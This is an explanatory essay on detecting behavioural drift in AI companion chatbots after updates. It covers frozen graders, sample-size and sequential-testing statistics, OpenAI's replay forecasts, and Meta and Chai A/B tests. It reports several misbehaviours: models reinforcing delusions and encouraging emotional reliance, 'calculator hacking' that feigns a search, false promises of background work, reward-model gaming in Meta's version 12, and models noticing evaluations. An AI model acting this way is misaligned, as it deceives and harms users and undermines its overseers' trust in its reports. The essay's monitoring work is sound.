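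Updating a grading model often changes how it scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared older and newer versions of models as essay graders, and all five updates changed the grader's severity, in no consistent direction. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had three pairs of open models score the same research proposals to test the common belief that newer graders are harsher. The newer Qwen was more lenient. The newer Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so its scores barely distinguished between them.

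In principle, an operator could apply the correction before and after each change of grader. This is practical for common behaviours, and in one of Lee and colleagues' examples about 200 human-labelled cases were enough for a margin of error of plus or minus 5 percentage points. But rare behaviours require too many labels. Among 1,000 harmless users, a grader with 99.9% specificity will wrongly flag about one person and a grader with 99.8% specificity about two. Telling these graders apart reliably would take tens of thousands of human labels.

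The operator should instead relabel the old and the new conversations with one frozen grader, meaning the same model, prompt and settings. The false alarms then add about the same amount to both rates and cancel when the operator subtracts one from the other:

observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference.

With the grader in the example, a true rise of 0.03 points appears as a rise of 0.024. As long as the grader makes the same errors on both sets of conversations, it makes a real change look a little smaller but cannot create a false one.

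To freeze a grader, the operator has to keep the old conversations and the same model. A supplier may alter or withdraw a commercial model, which is a reason to use an open model on the operator's own servers. Pinterest fixes the version of its grader where it can. When an alert fires, Pinterest also grades the same items again and sends the most influential violations to human experts before accepting that anything has changed, as Dobi and colleagues describe. A companion operator could have people check every flagged case. In a group of 287,000 users, the grader in the example would flag about 630, nearly 290 of them wrongly. Human checks would remove those false alarms, but staff would have to read some of the most private conversations on the service.

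Some operators will still rely on a grader that they do not control. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to tell whether the grader or the product has changed. The operator keeps a set of old replies with human labels and repeatedly runs them through the current grader, mixed in with new traffic. Changes to the product cannot alter these old replies, so if their scores move, the grader has changed. In tests on general helpfulness ratings, the method detected a switch in the grader from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the product.

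But neither a frozen grader nor a set of old replies helps if the grader judges the new version's style less accurately than the old one's. Suppose both versions of a companion agree with 34% of unfounded beliefs. The old version agrees effusively and the grader catches 90% of cases, while the new one agrees drily and the grader catches 70%. If specificity is 95% for both, the observed rates are 34% and 27%, so the new version appears to have improved when it has not.

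*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that when Mistral Large graded answers to biology exam questions, it was barely better than chance on one model's answers and clearly better on another's. Applying the same correction to both models could reverse which of them appeared more accurate. The remedy is to have people label a sample of replies from each version and to check that the grader's sensitivity and specificity are similar for both. This check matters most after a change of model, when the tone of every reply may be different.

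### How many users a comparison needs

Even a perfect grader leaves chance variation, since a different week would bring different users. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give the standard formula for the number of users needed in each of two equal groups:

n = 2 p̄ (1 − p̄) (1.96 + 0.84)² / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 have the same meaning as in the prepared tests above. For a rise from 0.15% to 0.18% of users, p̄ is 0.00165 and the difference is 0.0003, so each group needs about 287,000 users. With the imperfect grader from the example, the measured rate rises from about 0.22% to about 0.24%, and each group needs about 630,000 users.

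A small app can reliably detect only large relative changes in rare outcomes. Suppose it has 50,000 weekly users and splits them evenly between two versions. If 0.15% of users show heightened attachment, each group contains about 38 such people, and the smallest rise the app could reliably detect would be to about 0.26%. Collecting data for more weeks helps less than it might seem, because most of the users are the same people each week.

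More common behaviours are much easier to track. If 5% of an app's users showed heightened attachment, which is plausible for a dedicated companion, detecting the same relative rise (to 6%) would require about 8,200 users in each group. Detecting a rise in agreement with unfounded beliefs from 34% to 38% would require about 2,300 belief turns in each group, each from a different user. A small operator is therefore better off tracking how the companion replies in a few common situations than counting its most troubled users.

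It can also look for large changes in how the companion treats those users. If the share of undesired replies to attached users fell from 20% to 10%, about 200 replies to attached users from each version would be enough to detect the change. But if those replies were only 0.03% of messages, the rate for ChatGPT, the grader would have to search about 670,000 messages per version to find 200.

### Counting users, not turns

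All these figures assume independent observations. Forty turns from one user are not independent, because the same memory, persona settings and habits of speech shape every reply. In the companion conversations Nguyen and colleagues studied, five transcripts contained 61% of the turns with signs of overreliance, and one contained 24%. The result of comparing two versions could depend on which group the user in that one transcript was in.

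In a toy example by Zhou, Lu and Shallah at Apple, treating every session as independent gives a required sample of 1,440 sessions in each group. Allowing for the similarity of sessions from the same user raises this to 949 users, or almost 4,000 sessions. On real data, an experiment needed four weeks rather than the one week estimated with the simple formula.

The analysis can correct for this by resampling users rather than turns, a method called the cluster bootstrap. The computer draws users at random from the cohort, with replacement, until it has as many as the cohort contains. Each user brings all of their turns, and a user drawn twice counts twice. The computer then recalculates the rate and repeats the process, say, 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results gives the margin of error. If five people produce most of a cohort's turns, the margin will be appropriately wide.

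The same procedure can account for uncertainty about the grader. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, also draws new plausible values for the grader's sensitivity and specificity in each round, then applies the correction formula. The resulting interval covers both kinds of uncertainty, but not uncertainty about the definition itself, such as the clinicians' disagreement over what counts as a good reply.

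### Repeated looks and many categories

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm one time in 20 if the operator runs it once, on a date fixed in advance. Drift monitoring runs every day, and each test is another chance for noise to cause a false alarm. The usual method runs a new significance test on a moving window after every observation. When Li applied it to data streams in which nothing changed, it raised a false alarm on 75% of them.

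Sequential tests allow repeated checks of the data. Li's version works like a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and wagers part of it on each new observation. If nothing has changed, the bets are at best fair, and the chance that the stake reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the monitoring continues. The operator can therefore check at any time and raise an alarm when the stake reaches 20. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) gave A/B tests the same kind of guarantee.

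A test with no end date must reserve part of its false-alarm allowance for later checks, so it detects changes more slowly than a test with a deadline. When an operator must decide within two or three weeks whether to keep an update, a group sequential design works better. It fixes the number of checks in advance and sets a boundary for each one. *Let Them Peek* (Perini, Garrard and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to about 2,000 online experiments at Meta. The average experiment ended after 8 days instead of 14, and the false-alarm rate stayed close to the 10% that the team had allowed.

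They also had to correct for returning users, because a second day of data from the same people adds less information than a day from new people. Companion users tend to return often, so an operator that skipped this correction would stop its experiment too early and be too confident in the result. However, the experiments tracked a business measure, and a rare behaviour may not produce enough cases in two weeks for any design to detect a change.

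Tracking many behaviours raises the chance of a false alarm, just as checking repeatedly does. Chu and colleagues' scheme gives 5 × 7 = 35 comparisons between two versions. If nothing has changed, a test at the 5% level will still flag one or two of them on average. Using only an overall score could hide drift, as Kaplan's did. In Li's tests, a mild decline confined to one topic never triggered a monitor of the overall score, but separate monitors for each topic could detect it.

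The Benjamini-Hochberg method of false-discovery control keeps the 35 comparisons separate while limiting the share of reported changes that are false. The analyst calculates a p-value for each comparison (the probability of a difference at least that large if nothing had changed) and ranks them from smallest to largest. The analyst then compares the smallest with 5% × 1/35, the next with 5% × 2/35, and so on, finds the last p-value in the ranking that is below its limit, and reports that comparison and all those before it. On average, no more than about 5% of the reported changes will be false.

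Free software such as *evalci* (2026) applies the procedure to every comparison, including those an analyst might prefer to leave out. A stricter rule such as Holm's, which limits the chance of any false alarm, makes sense when each alarm would lead the operator to withdraw an update. An operator can also test the whole pipeline by comparing two random samples of users on the same version, a live counterpart to the null test described earlier.

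### Finding behaviours that nobody listed

Graders find only behaviours that someone has already defined. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to find others from users' reactions. OpenAI used language models to search past ChatGPT conversations for points where the user's mood got worse, assess whether ChatGPT's behaviour might explain the change, and group the diagnoses into themes. The conversations came from users whose settings allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

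Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. It is hard to imagine some of these faults appearing in a prepared test. In one conversation, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row by asking permission to take the obvious next step. In another, the user waited for hours while ChatGPT kept promising to finish work in the background, which it could not do.

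The method also detected differences between versions without needing a hypothesis about what they would be. GPT-5's faults more often concerned its tone, which was less colloquial than GPT-4o's, but it made fewer untrue statements. Sheahan reports that the results remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They also matched users' complaints on social media at the time, so the method can find drift that people notice. In a companion, it might well detect the jealousy towards new friends imagined earlier, since users would probably object to it.

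A theme found in this way is only a lead. The operator still has to define the theme, check a grader against human labels, and compare fresh conversations from the old and new versions, because reusing the conversations that suggested the theme would make a chance pattern look like a finding. The results also depend on which model does the search. GPT-5 was better at recognising faults than OpenAI's older o3 and o1, so a longer list of problems this year may only mean that the search has improved.

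A larger weakness for companions is that the search begins with unhappy users. People's moods also drop for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, so the operator will review some conversations needlessly. More seriously, some harmful replies are pleasant to receive. A user who believes that her colleagues are plotting against her may be relieved when the chatbot agrees, and the search would then miss her conversation.

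## Replaying the same conversations through two models

An operator can run users' past conversations through a different model to see how it would have replied. This method, called replay, keeps the variety of real use that prepared tests lack. Users never receive the new replies, so a harmful update cannot hurt them while the operator studies it.

The operator draws a random sample of recent conversations and cuts each one off just after a user's message. The old model and the new one each write the next reply, and one frozen grader labels both sets. In the running example, both models would reply to the woman who believes her colleagues are plotting against her, after exactly the same conversation.

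Let r(X → Y) be the share of replies of type *a* when model X continues conversations that users had with model Y. The difference between two replays of the same conversations is

r(new → old) − r(old → old) = Σ w(s | old) × [p_new(a | s) − p_old(a | s)].

Both replays use the same weights w, so a change in traffic cannot contribute to the difference. In the invented example of June and July, a change in traffic hid the drift by keeping the overall rate of agreement the same. Replaying June's conversations through both versions would give 34% for the old one and 42.4% for the new one (80% × 48% + 20% × 20%). The operator could also replay July's conversations through the old version, which would give 25%. The nine-point drop from June's 34% would be the effect of traffic alone.

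This works even if the operator never sorts beliefs into mild and grave, because both models answer the same messages. Pairing the replies can also reduce the data needed. Suppose that on 9% of belief turns only the new version agrees, and on 5% only the old version does. Agreement has then risen by 4 points, as in the rise from 34% to 38% that required about 2,300 turns from each version. With paired replies, about 680 turns are enough, because turns on which both versions behave alike add almost no noise. The saving shrinks when a behaviour is rare and appears almost at random. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which tracks mostly rare behaviours, reports that allowing for pairing hardly changed the margins of error in comparisons of replayed and live replies.

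### OpenAI's forecasts for ChatGPT

OpenAI uses replay to forecast how often a new model will misbehave, and calls the method Deployment Simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tests the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. All of them came from the "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer, in four releases of the GPT-5 series. The sample covers only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it leaves out Temporary Chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. None of the conversations came from a dedicated companion app.

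Graders labelled replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use. Two matter most for companions. Williams and colleagues define "emotional reliance" as encouraging harmful dependency, exclusivity or manipulation in the relationship with the user, and "mental health" as mirroring, reinforcing or escalating delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. The "mental health" category is close to the running example.

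The main test was to forecast GPT-5.4's rates in live conversations during the second and third weeks after its release. The team made these forecasts by having GPT-5.4 continue conversations from GPT-5.2. It registered the first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the live rates. The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect.

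Replay was good at predicting the direction of large changes. The team compared it with Challenging Prompts, a prepared test that OpenAI builds from real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Across the three changes of model, 13 rates of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts predicted 7 (54%). But three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where it recorded no failures by any model and so could not predict a direction. Without extremism, the gap is smaller, with 9 out of 10 for replay and 7 out of 10 for Challenging Prompts. Across all the tracked behaviours, replay predicted the direction of 84% of large changes.

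Replay did less well at predicting the rates themselves. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might appear as 15 or 6.7. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate on 11 of the 20 behaviours than assuming that every rate would stay where it had been under GPT-5.2, but its average score was no better. It was more accurate on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on 3 of the other nine. This pattern is partly inevitable, since assuming no change works very well for rates that change little, but an operator does not know in advance which behaviours those will be.

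The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for violent wrongdoing was exactly right. The largest error was a factor of 21, for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

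The first row is more worrying for companions. The forecast rate of replies that encourage emotional dependence was slightly below the previous rate, but the actual rate was about two and a half times the previous one. Replies that reinforce delusions were also forecast to become slightly rarer, but their rate rose by about half. These are only two behaviours in one release, and both are rare in ChatGPT, but they are the ones a companion operator would most want to forecast.

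Replay can also reveal behaviours that nobody has listed. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team's automated search of replayed conversations would have found it before that model's release, though this was a retrospective test on one fairly common behaviour. A search of replayed replies might similarly find that a companion has become jealous of users' friends, even if no user had complained. OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

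### Whether the model can tell

Replayed conversations look much less like tests than prepared prompts do. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own conversations and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with 99% to 100% of transcripts from prepared tests. In its written reasoning before answering, the model also explicitly mentioned being tested about as rarely in replay as in real use.

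The prepared tests in this comparison were exam questions, coding tasks and scenarios meant to tempt a model into misconduct. The model often recognised them as tests by their format. A prepared conversation about loneliness might be harder to recognise. Still, the result answers one objection to prepared tests fairly well, at least for ordinary chat and this model.

Replayed conversations may not pass for real use with every model or in every setting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with a second model imitating the software tools. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Part of the gap may come from Astra itself rather than the replay, since the older GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 2.8% on the same tasks.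 An operator that adopts replay should repeat this comparison with each new model.

### Where the errors come from

A forecast can fail because the replay environment differs from the live product, or because people bring different conversations to the new model. Williams and colleagues separated these causes with three comparisons.

| First rate | Second rate | What the gap measures |
|---|---|---|
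| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.4's conversations | GPT-5.4 live | Mismatch between the replay environment and the live product |
| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations | GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.4's conversations | Change in the conversations |
| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations | GPT-5.4 live | The whole forecast error |

In the first row, the model and the conversations are the same, so a perfect replay would show no gap apart from chance. In the second row, only the conversations differ. The third gap is the product of the first two when all three are expressed as ratios. If the replay environment hides half of the cases and the new conversations contain half as many cases as the old ones, replay will give the right result by luck.

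The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was generating replies with different software from the live product's, a problem it has since corrected. Changed conversations are therefore unlikely to explain all of the threefold error on emotional reliance.

The harassment row in the forecast table shows why an operator looking for drift should replay the old model too, rather than compare the new model's replayed replies with the old model's recorded ones. GPT-5.2's harassment rate was 56.0 in live use but only 37.6 when the team replayed it, so replaying lowered the measured rate by about a third. The new model's forecast of 36.5 therefore suggests a large improvement when compared with GPT-5.2's live rate, but correctly suggests little change when compared with its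 replayed rate. The live rate rose by 13%.

OpenAI adopted this rule in July 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By then, the typical error from the environment had fallen to a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content, but it was still 1.5 for behaviours such as hiding uncertainty. The company compared two replays and forecast that replies breaking its mental health rules would fall by roughly 40% from GPT-5.5. This was one of two statistically significant changes among the disallowed-content categories, using a lenient 10% threshold and no correction for multiple comparisons.

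The company could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the replay software too much. A companion operator that wants to check its own forecasts would have to keep both the replay software and the grader unchanged until it has the results.

### Variation while the model stays the same

Williams and colleagues also tracked weekly rates in live traffic for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They compared how much each rate varied while one model was in service with how much it changed from one model to the next. For the median behaviour, the variation within a model's time in service was larger than the change between models. The change between models was larger only for the most changeable behaviours, those above the 75th percentile.

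So a modest change in a companion's rate of agreement between the month before an update and the month after may have nothing to do with the update. Traffic is not necessarily the cause of the variation within a release, because OpenAI altered the system prompt and made other adjustments while the model stayed the same. Those changes are behavioural drift by the definition used here. Chance also contributes, since GPT-5's sample of 200,000 conversations covers almost 14 weeks, and a behaviour that occurs in 5 of every 100,000 replies would appear in the sample less than once a week on average.

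Replay can separate these causes. The operator can hold the model and the system prompt constant and replay conversations from different weeks, which measures the effect of traffic. It can then replay one week's conversations under each system prompt, which measures the effect of the edit. This requires a dated record of every prompt the operator used.

The weekly variation also affects which conversations to replay. A long period covers more kinds of use and evens out seasonal swings, but recent conversations probably resemble next month's more closely. The team sampled from long periods and later concluded that recent data might have worked better.

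### What outsiders can learn from public conversations

An outside auditor, who has no access to an operator's conversations, can replay public ones instead. WildChat is a collection of about a million chats from April 2023 to May 2024. Its makers offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and users agreed to the release of their anonymised conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and compared the results with live ChatGPT rates.

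Replaying WildChat conversations gave an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would show less of a given misbehaviour in live use in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. These results are a useful hint about a model, but weak evidence that a particular behaviour has drifted.

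Outsiders are also at a disadvantage because companies do not usually publish a model's raw reasoning. Without it, some misbehaviour, such as knowingly presenting false information as fact, is hard to recognise. When the graders could not see the reasoning, the average error for such behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance. Agreement with an unfounded belief is visible in the reply, so an auditor of companions would probably lose less accuracy without the reasoning.

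*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. The public data gave a rough idea of which behaviours were common and which were rare, with 95% of the estimates falling within a factor of about 11 of the actual rates. The estimates were least accurate for behaviours tied to long tasks with tools.

Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything misaligned. Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in synthetic conversations, had also scored 11 of these models, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll warn that both methods may be measuring general quality, such as accuracy and sensible refusals, rather than the serious misconduct that Petri is meant to detect. They also note that an OpenAI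 grader may favour OpenAI's models. A second grader gave almost the same order, but it was also an OpenAI model.

WildChat does not represent companion conversations well. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. Conversations donated by companion users, like those Nguyen and colleagues used, would be more representative, but an auditor can usually replay them only through a bare model. The large gaps that Kirgis and colleagues found between ChatGPT's chat interface and its API suggest that the results might not carry over to the app.

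### What a companion replay would leave out

OpenAI's replays regenerate only one reply, so the conversation before it still contains the old model's replies. Suppose the old companion has spent forty turns gently asking the woman what she has actually seen. The new model receives those turns as its own earlier replies and may continue in the same way, even if it would have agreed with her in a new conversation. The replay would then understate the drift. It would be realistic for the day of the update, when users continue conversations that the old model began, but less so for the following month.

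The second comparison in OpenAI's error analysis gives some idea of the size of this problem. GPT-5.4's own conversations differed from GPT-5.2's in what users wrote and in which model wrote the earlier replies. Together, these differences changed no rate by more than a factor of about 2.5. Early experiments with replaying several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. But those results come from ChatGPT as a whole, where most use is practical, and they may not hold for a companion chat that runs to hundreds of turns. An operator could look for the effect by comparing the two models separately on opening messages and on messages from late in a conversation.

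Replay also stops before the user answers. If the new companion agrees that the colleagues are plotting, the woman may reveal more, stop checking the belief with friends or come back every night. If it pushes back, she may learn to phrase things differently or leave. Replay data doesn't include these reactions or their effects on later conversations. An operator can add a simulated user to continue the conversation, but the replay then has the same faults as other tests with simulated users.

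The other difficulty is restoring the context the original model had. A companion's reply may depend on stored notes about the user, a persona the user wrote and a system prompt that the operator has since edited. If the replay omits these, both models respond as they would to a new user. Bensal and colleagues found that memory notes alone can greatly increase a model's agreement with mistaken views, so a replay without the notes could miss drift that appears only when the new model has them.

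Removing personal details can also cause errors. In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI suspected that removing them was causing false alarms about fabricated facts, and that the effect might differ between the two models it was comparing. Such errors might be especially likely with a companion that talks about a user's sister by name. An operator can avoid this problem by leaving the names in, but this gives users less privacy.

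OpenAI's work on coding agents suggests how to restore missing context. An agent's next step depends on files that may have changed since the original conversation, so Williams and colleagues rebuilt the code as it was at the time. They also gave the model simulating the tools access to the original results and a store of similar ones. Another model then tried to pick the real transcript from a pair. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A companion operator could save the memory notes, persona settings and system prompt in use at each sampled message, then replay the old model on its own conversations and check that the rates match the live ones.

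With that in place, replay can isolate some changes in a companion but not others.

| What changed | What replay can measure |
|---|---|
| Model or system prompt | The effect on the next reply, with the user's memory and persona restored |
| Memory system | The effect on the next reply, if the operator rebuilds the notes from past conversations with the new system |
| Routing or safety filter | The effect on the next reply, if the replay includes the router and the filter |
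| Traffic | The effect on the overall rate, from replaying old and recent conversations through one fixed version |
| The relationship, as it lengthens | Differences between new and old versions at a given point, but not how the new version would have shaped the relationship |
| Users' reactions to the new version | Nothing |

OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.5 illustrate the row on routing and filters. They covered only the model, without the other safety layers, and the company expected users to meet fewer bad replies than the forecasts implied. The forecasts would not have shown drift caused by a new filter. Replay also requires the old version to remain available. If a supplier has withdrawn it, the operator has only its recorded replies, and any difference between those and the new model's replies may come from the replay environment.

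Offline results can also differ from live results after an update. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on changes to ChatGPT that August, describes long conversations between new models and simulated users designed to be difficult. In these conversations, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies complied with the self-harm rules, a statistically significant drop from 96.7% for the model it replaced. In online experiments with real users, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm. It released the model and said it would investigate the disparity.

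## Assigning users at random to old and new versions

A replay test ends before the user answers the new version's reply, so an operator has to let some users talk to the new version to learn how they react and how the companion then treats them. In an A/B test, the operator randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares the two groups over the same period.

Groups not assigned at random usually differ from the start. For instance, people who install an update on its first day may be heavier users than those who wait. When only chance decides who gets the new version, the two groups have on average the same mix of ages, moods, persona settings and reasons for using a companion. *Assign Experiment Variants at Scale in Online Controlled Experiments* (2022) notes that this also applies to characteristics nobody has observed. Holidays and news events also reach both groups equally.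 In a correctly run test, as Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues explain in *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), the new version is the only consistent difference between the groups, so it must have caused any gap too large to be due to chance.

In the invented example of June and July, a change in traffic hid the companion's growing agreement with unfounded beliefs. If the operator had kept a random half of its users on the old version in July, the companion's agreement rate would have been 25% in that half and 34% in the other, and the nine-point gap would have revealed the drift.

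Random assignment makes the groups alike only at the start. If the new version agrees more readily, its users may begin to confide graver beliefs, and people who dislike flattery may leave. The gap between the groups then has two parts:

gap = Σ w_old(s) × [p_new(a | s) − p_old(a | s)] + Σ [w_new(s) − w_old(s)] × p_new(a | s).

The first sum is behavioural drift, and the second is traffic change, which here is itself an effect of the new version. Both may matter to the operator. The operator can largely isolate the drift by comparing replies to the first unfounded belief each user expresses after assignment, before the new version has had much time to influence what that user writes.

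### Setting up the test

An operator should assign each user, rather than each message, to a version, because each reply depends on the ones before it. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe a chatbot on the companion app Chai that picked one of three models at random for every reply. Each reply was based on the conversation so far, including the other models' replies, and they suggest that this let each model take on some of the others' strengths. In a test, this mixing would make differences between the versions harder to detect.

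Meta observed this kind of copying while training the model behind its user-made AI characters. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report hiding emojis from the model that scored the replies, so that training could not directly reward emoji use. Average emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 because the chatbot imitated earlier turns in the conversation.

A returning user's chat history and memory contain the old version's replies, so the new version is likely to imitate them to some extent, even when the operator assigns versions by user. New users have no such history, so analysing them separately shows the new version's behaviour more clearly, though it cannot show how an update affects established relationships.

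Both versions have to run at the same time, because the mix of users can change. Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)*, tested a spoken chatbot on Amazon's Alexa and found that its users varied with the time of day, the weekday and the season. The researchers expected more children during the summer holidays, for example. They therefore ran all the versions in an experiment at the same time. They also discarded ratings from returning users, whose earlier conversations could have influenced their scores.

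The test measures the effect of every difference between the versions, including differences unrelated to the wording of replies, such as speed. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports that when Chai delayed its replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter. If a new model is slower than the old one, the operator can delay the old one's replies to match.

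Before looking at any results, the operator should write down which behaviours it will compare, which grader it will use, when the test will end and how large a change would stop the release. Otherwise a team keen to release its update can search through dozens of measures until it finds a favourable one. The plan should also set a limit on harm, since the test may give some people a worse companion, often without asking them first.

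It is wise to begin with the A/A test suggested earlier, which compares two random groups on the same version. *Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025), a study of recommended content, added a duplicate group to its experiment and found no significant differences in clicks, reading time, sharing or retention. In *Assign Experiment Variants at Scale*, however, an A/A test revealed that a company's software was not splitting users in the intended proportions.

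Counting the users in each group can expose this fault. If an operator splits 100,000 users evenly at random, each group should contain between about 49,700 and 50,300 people 19 times out of 20. A split of 50,800 to 49,200 means something is wrong. The count is worth repeating during the real test because the new version could, for example, crash on older phones and remove those users from the data, so that the two groups are no longer comparable.

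### Meta's tests of its AI characters

CharacterFlywheel is the most detailed public account of repeated A/B tests on a social chatbot. It covers 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight between August 2024 and spring 2025. For each release, Meta typically assigned 10% of traffic to the new version and 10% to the current one, and compared them over seven days.

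The result is a percentage called lift:

lift = 100 × (average in the new group / average in the old group − 1).

If users of the old version are active on 20% of days and users of the new version on 21%, the lift is 5%. Meta calculates lift for two measures. Engagement breadth is how regularly the average user engages during the week. Engagement depth is how much people engage, counting only those who engage at all. Depth can be misleading because it would increase if a version drove away its lightest users, even if nobody chatted more.

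| Version | Released | Breadth lift | Depth lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | August 2024 | −0.4% (±1.3) | +3.5% (±4.4) |
| 9 | September 2024 | +1.7% (±1.0) | +1.4% (±4.5) |
| 10 | September 2024 | +2.1% (±1.2) | +3.8% (±3.5) |
| 11 | October 2024 | +4.5% (±1.0) | +18.2% (±2.5) |
| 12 | November 2024 | +0.05% (±0.4) | −2.9% (±2.7) |
| 13 | January 2025 | +2.1% (±0.6) | +19.4% (±2.3) |
| 14 | February 2025 | +8.8% (±2.4) | +11.2% (±3.9) |
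| 15 | March 2025 | +0.4% (±0.5) | +5.0% (±1.0) |

Nie and colleagues summarise this as positive lift for seven of the eight releases, which is true of each measure separately. But only six releases improved on both measures, and only four did so by more than the margin of error. The figures also describe whole releases rather than individual features. Version 9 introduced image generation, which alone raised breadth by 1.7%, about as much as the entire release.

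A live test of version 12 revealed a failure that an offline score had missed. Meta trains a reward model to predict which replies people will prefer, then trains the chatbot to score well on it. On prompts from user traffic, version 12's replies scored higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, which looked like a great success. On prompts from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%. The chatbot had learned to produce replies that scored well rather than replies people preferred, and users in the live test engaged no more often than before and less deeply. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% on the reward model as a warning.

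According to Nie and colleagues, emoji use also spiked at versions 11 and 12, and the team reduced it in later versions. This is hard to reconcile with their appendix, where 16% to 17% of replies have emojis in those two versions, compared with 20% to 28% in the first eight. They report that the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60% across the versions. The appendix also shows a rise, from 47.3% in version 1 to 63.0% in version 8, but it has no sentiment figures for later versions.

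Meta took both style measures from replies that each version generated to selected prompts, not from the live groups. It labelled these replies with simple rules or a language model. The published results show that later versions replied more cheerfully to those prompts and that most of them increased engagement, but not whether people in the test groups received more cheerful replies or whether the cheerfulness kept them talking.

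A companion operator could fill this gap by grading a random sample of conversations from each group. In the running example, it would compare both how often each version agreed with unfounded beliefs and how often users came back. Meta reports reducing repetitive phrases in live traffic by 60%, so it can evidently measure some behaviour there.

### Chai's earlier tests

By 2023, Chai was running large A/B tests on its companion app. Irvine and colleagues first assigned new and existing users to separate groups and compared the length of their conversations over 12 hours. Versions that beat the previous best entered a second test, where at least 10,000 new users per group were kept on one version for 30 days. Because the app was growing and changing, Chai compared only groups from the same test.

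Lu and colleagues also ran 30-day tests in 2024. Their main measure was engagement, meaning the time that users spent chatting, but they also compared groups by a retention ratio:

q(k) = R_new(k) / R_old(k),

where R(k) is the share of a group's original members who use the app on day *k* after joining. If 1,200 of 10,000 people on the new version are active on day 30, and 1,000 of 10,000 on the old one, the ratio is 1.2. Dividing by the original number of members means that the people who left still count, which avoids the weakness in Meta's depth measure.

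The choice of outcome made a large difference. In one 30-day test, Chai compared three ways of selecting the most engaging reply with a baseline that made no selection.

| Chai selected replies that users were likely to | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Accept without asking for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Answer and accept | +16.8% | +30.3% |

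The version with the longest conversations had the smallest gain in retention. But both measures describe users, so the operator cannot learn from them what the companion was saying.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

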